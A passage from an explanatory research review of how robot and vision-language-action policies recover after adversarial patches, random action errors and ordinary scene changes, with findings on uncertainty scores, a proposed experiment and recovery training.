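After two seconds of attack with an adversarial patch on LIBERO-Long, the robot recovered in 36.2% of 69 episodes, all of which had succeeded in undisturbed runs. This recovery rate was about 51 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3) than after equally large errors in one direction. The patch did more lasting harm than one-directional errors in all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks.

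The LIBERO-Long robot was already having some difficulty at the onset, probably because Wu and colleagues' definition of onset excludes small changes. The typical onset came at step 58, when the patch had been in view for almost three seconds, so small changes could have added up by then. On LIBERO-Goal, the typical onset came at step 10, and nearly all the robots recovered.

The original OpenVLA, which has the same backbone but produces its actions differently, also recovered less often after the adversarial patch than after a random patch. It recovered in 29% versus 56% of episodes at the onset, and in 3% versus 42% two seconds later. Each comparison used only 33 or 34 episodes, and Wu and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with matched action errors on this model.

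### Does the attack add harm beyond distance?

The optimised patch did more lasting harm than random action errors of the same size and duration. Wu and colleagues didn't match how far the errors moved the robot, so this doesn't establish that the patch would do more harm than random errors that moved it equally far.

Errors that keep changing direction partly cancel out, so they probably move the robot less than errors in one direction. Even errors in one direction can have less effect than the patch. The robot's action has seven components: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Wu and colleagues measured the size of an error by its average over these components, and an error in a random direction is spread across all seven. If the patch put the whole error into the three movement components, the error in each would be 7/3 (about 2.3) times as large as if it were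 spread evenly over all seven. The patch might therefore have moved the gripper much further than a random error of the same measured size.

Lost time is another possible cause of failure. A robot may make no progress during a two-second attack, yet it has the same number of steps left afterward as a robot that worked undisturbed. Every failure in the experiment ended with the robot running out of steps, and no object left the workspace. This could happen because the policy could not choose useful actions in an unfamiliar state, or because the robot just needed more time. Allowing extra time after the attack would help to distinguish these explanations.

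Wu and colleagues also didn't measure how unfamiliar the resulting states were to the policy. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that harm can continue after an attack ends, but weaker evidence that the unfamiliarity of those states is the reason.

### How well unfamiliarity predicts failure

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, did measure unfamiliarity, though without an attacker. They worked with SmolVLA, a small robot policy, and scored how poorly its demonstrations cover a new observation:

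u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

Here z is the policy's internal representation of the new observation, and Z contains the representations of the training observations. The function k gives the similarity of two representations, from 0 to 1, and K holds the similarities among the training observations. I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. With a single training observation, the score reduces to 1 − k²/(1 + λ), which is close to 0 when the two observations are identical and 1 when their similarity is 0.

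Keller and colleagues changed the robot's starting observations in many ways, such as dimming the lights, rewording the instruction and moving objects. For each change, they measured how reliably the score distinguished changed observations from unchanged ones and how much the robot's success rate fell. These two measurements had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79 for two versions of the score above and for a third score based on disagreement between two separately trained policies.

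The correlation had large exceptions. Among the changes that a score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Some changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points. The researchers also chose which changes to test, so a different selection could give a different correlation.

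The correlation covers both unusual observations, such as when the wrist camera is blacked out and only the policy's input changes, and unusual states, such as when an object is moved. A low score does not prove that an observation is true. In one test, Keller and colleagues turned the arm's joints by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and one version of the score ranked a changed observation above an unchanged one 97% of the time. In another, they left the arm alone and misreported the gripper's position by 3 centimetres. The same version then ranked the changed observation higher only 62% of the time, and the other version did no better than chance (50%).

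In a more direct test of the mechanism, the researchers switched the instruction partway through an episode to that of a different task the policy had trained on. They left the images and the robot's readings of its own position unaltered. Over the next 50 steps, these two inputs, scored separately for unfamiliarity, scored higher than at the same steps of an undisturbed run 59% to 68% of the time. The robot's changed behaviour had apparently led it into somewhat less familiar states. The effect was modest, and the test used only two starting positions per task.

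Unfamiliarity predicted failure much less well when nothing had been changed. Among a task's standard starting positions, the same three scores ranked a failure above a success only 55% to 61% of the time. This is partly due to chance, since the same policy often succeeded in one run and failed in another from the same position.

### Ordinary changes in what a robot sees

Robot policies can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions that nobody designed to make them fail. Li, Blank and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?*, tested three policies on versions of ten LIBERO tasks with changes in camera viewpoint, lighting, texture, image noise, object layout or the robot's initial state. The policies had trained without such variations:

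| Policy | Standard tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 85.8% | 36.6% |
| Flow-matching policy | 81.0% | 33.7% |
| ACT | 67.7% | 29.5% |

The drops are large, but they measure sensitivity to ordinary variation, not to a worst-case perturbation of bounded size. Classifiers also lose accuracy when the viewpoint or lighting changes, so the drops alone don't show that policies are more fragile. Because each change lasted for the whole episode, the results also don't separate the effect of unusual observations from the effect of the unusual states that followed.

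Li and colleagues also tried replacing each planned movement with the most similar one from the demonstrations, plus a limited correction. On the changed tasks, this raised success by only 4.0 points for ACT and 1.3 for Diffusion Policy, and lowered it by 0.6 for the flow-matching policy. A robot can thus fail even when it makes only familiar movements, presumably because it makes them in the wrong situations.

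### Unusual activations without altered observations

Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that defeated other robots without anyone altering those robots' observations, so the comparison with input perturbations is limited. They recorded the activations inside a victim's network while it played a normal opponent, then fitted a statistical model to them. The victim's activations against the adversarial opponent were less probable under this model than its activations against any other opponent tested.

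In one game, a robot has to run past a blocker. An adversarial blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up. When the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value, the runner won 99% of games. The runner had been losing because of what it observed, rather than because it was physically blocked.

But unusual activations alone did not make the victim lose. An opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as improbable as the adversarial opponent's, yet it won less than 1% of games in this task and in sumo wrestling. In a penalty shoot-out, random and motionless opponents won up to half of games. Wu and colleagues' robots also coped much better with random errors than with the optimised patch. Gleave and colleagues' opponents stayed in view throughout, however, so their experiment doesn't show whether the victims would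 have recovered once the strange behaviour stopped.

### A test that isolates the mechanism

To find out whether an attack leaves a policy in unusually bad states, an experimenter could attack for k steps, stop, and record how often the policy still succeeds. The experimenter would then repeat the measurement from states that random action errors had produced, choosing ones equally far from the undisturbed run. One way to measure the distance is

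d = √(Σᵢ [(xᵢ − xᵢ′)/σᵢ]²)

where xᵢ is one component of the disturbed state, such as the height of the gripper or the position of an object, xᵢ′ is its value in the undisturbed run, and σᵢ is how much it normally varies. Random errors may need to be larger or last longer than the attack to move the robot as far. Each pair of states should therefore also match in how much of the task is done and how much time is left, and any memory in the policy should come from clean observations.

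If the policy recovers equally often from both sets of states, the attack is just an efficient way of moving the robot a long way. If the policy recovers less often after the attack, the attack moved the robot to worse states at the same distance. The policy may handle these states badly, or the task may be hard for anyone to finish from them. To find out which, a human operator or a motion planner could take over from the same states. If they usually finish the task and the policy doesn't, the policy handles those states badly.

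An uncertainty score computed on clean images of the same states would help test whether unfamiliarity itself contributes to failures. If it does, the policy should fail more often in states with higher scores, even when distance and time left are the same.

### Training for recovery

Wu and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights on states that their robot had reached under attack. The input was the patched image, and the target was the action that the original policy would have chosen from a clean image. They then switched the weights on during attacks with patches that they hadn't used in training and that stayed in view. Switching them on one chunk after the attack began raised success from 7.7% to 47.4% on LIBERO-Long and from 21.4% to 88.1% on LIBERO-Goal. Switching them on after five chunks raised success only to 20.5% and 39.3%.

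Training on these states was no better than training on ordinary demonstration images with patches pasted on, which gave 48.7% and 85.7% after one chunk and 21.8% and 45.2% after five. Both methods probably taught the policy to ignore the patch rather than to recover from unusual states. The original policy supplied the target actions, so training couldn't teach it to recover better than it already did with clean images.

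Jo and colleagues used a more informative target. They trained a separate module to correct the policy's movements when a faulty joint took the arm too far from the path of a fault-free run. With one joint locked, the module raised π0.5's success rate from 48.4% to 55.2%, averaged over seven joints. It also helped when a joint had much higher friction, a fault not included in its training. The module keeps the robot near familiar states while the fault is present, and its training requires a fault-free path to follow. Adding noise to an expert's movements, as in the work on imitation learning, also supplies examples of how to get back on course.

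Attacks during reinforcement learning can help the agent if they leave enough steps unperturbed for it to learn from. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) tested DQN agents on Atari games with FGSM attacks and a budget of 0.004. When the attacker perturbed 20% or 40% of training steps, the agents regained their performance and later played almost as well as the original agent without an attack. When the attacker perturbed 80% or all of the steps, the agents didn't regain their performance during the experiment. *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (2019) reports the same pattern for CartPole. The agents that recovered did so through further learning, not within an episode, so these results don't establish that they could get out of a bad state once an attack had stopped.

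The protection may also cover only the situations that come up in training. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the adversarial blocker, the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A newly trained blocker then beat the retrained runner by lying on the ground and tripping it.

### Tasks that return the agent to familiar states

Many tasks bring the agent back to familiar states without any special training. In Pong, a new serve follows every point, which may partly explain why Kos and Song's agent coped so well when they perturbed only every tenth frame. A robot that misses a grasp can often lift its gripper and try again.

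The time an agent spends in unfamiliar states depends as much on how often it returns to familiar ones as on how often it leaves them. Suppose it leaves familiar states with probability p at each step and returns from unfamiliar ones with probability q. In the long run, it spends a share p/(p + q) of its time in unfamiliar states. If p is 1% and q is 20%, that share is about 5%. If q is also 1%, it is 50%.

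Wu and colleagues' results support this objection for random errors and brief attacks. Their robots finished the task in 85% to 93% of episodes even after two seconds of random action errors. On LIBERO-Goal, they recovered from the adversarial patch 93.5% of the time if it disappeared after one chunk. The objection is much weaker for longer attacks, since most of the robots failed after five chunks of it.

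Recovery depends on the policy as well as the task. In Han and colleagues' needle trials, for instance, π0.5 never recovered from a failed first attempt. Returning to a familiar state also doesn't undo what the agent has already lost. A Pong agent that misses the ball gets an ordinary serve next, but it has still lost the point.
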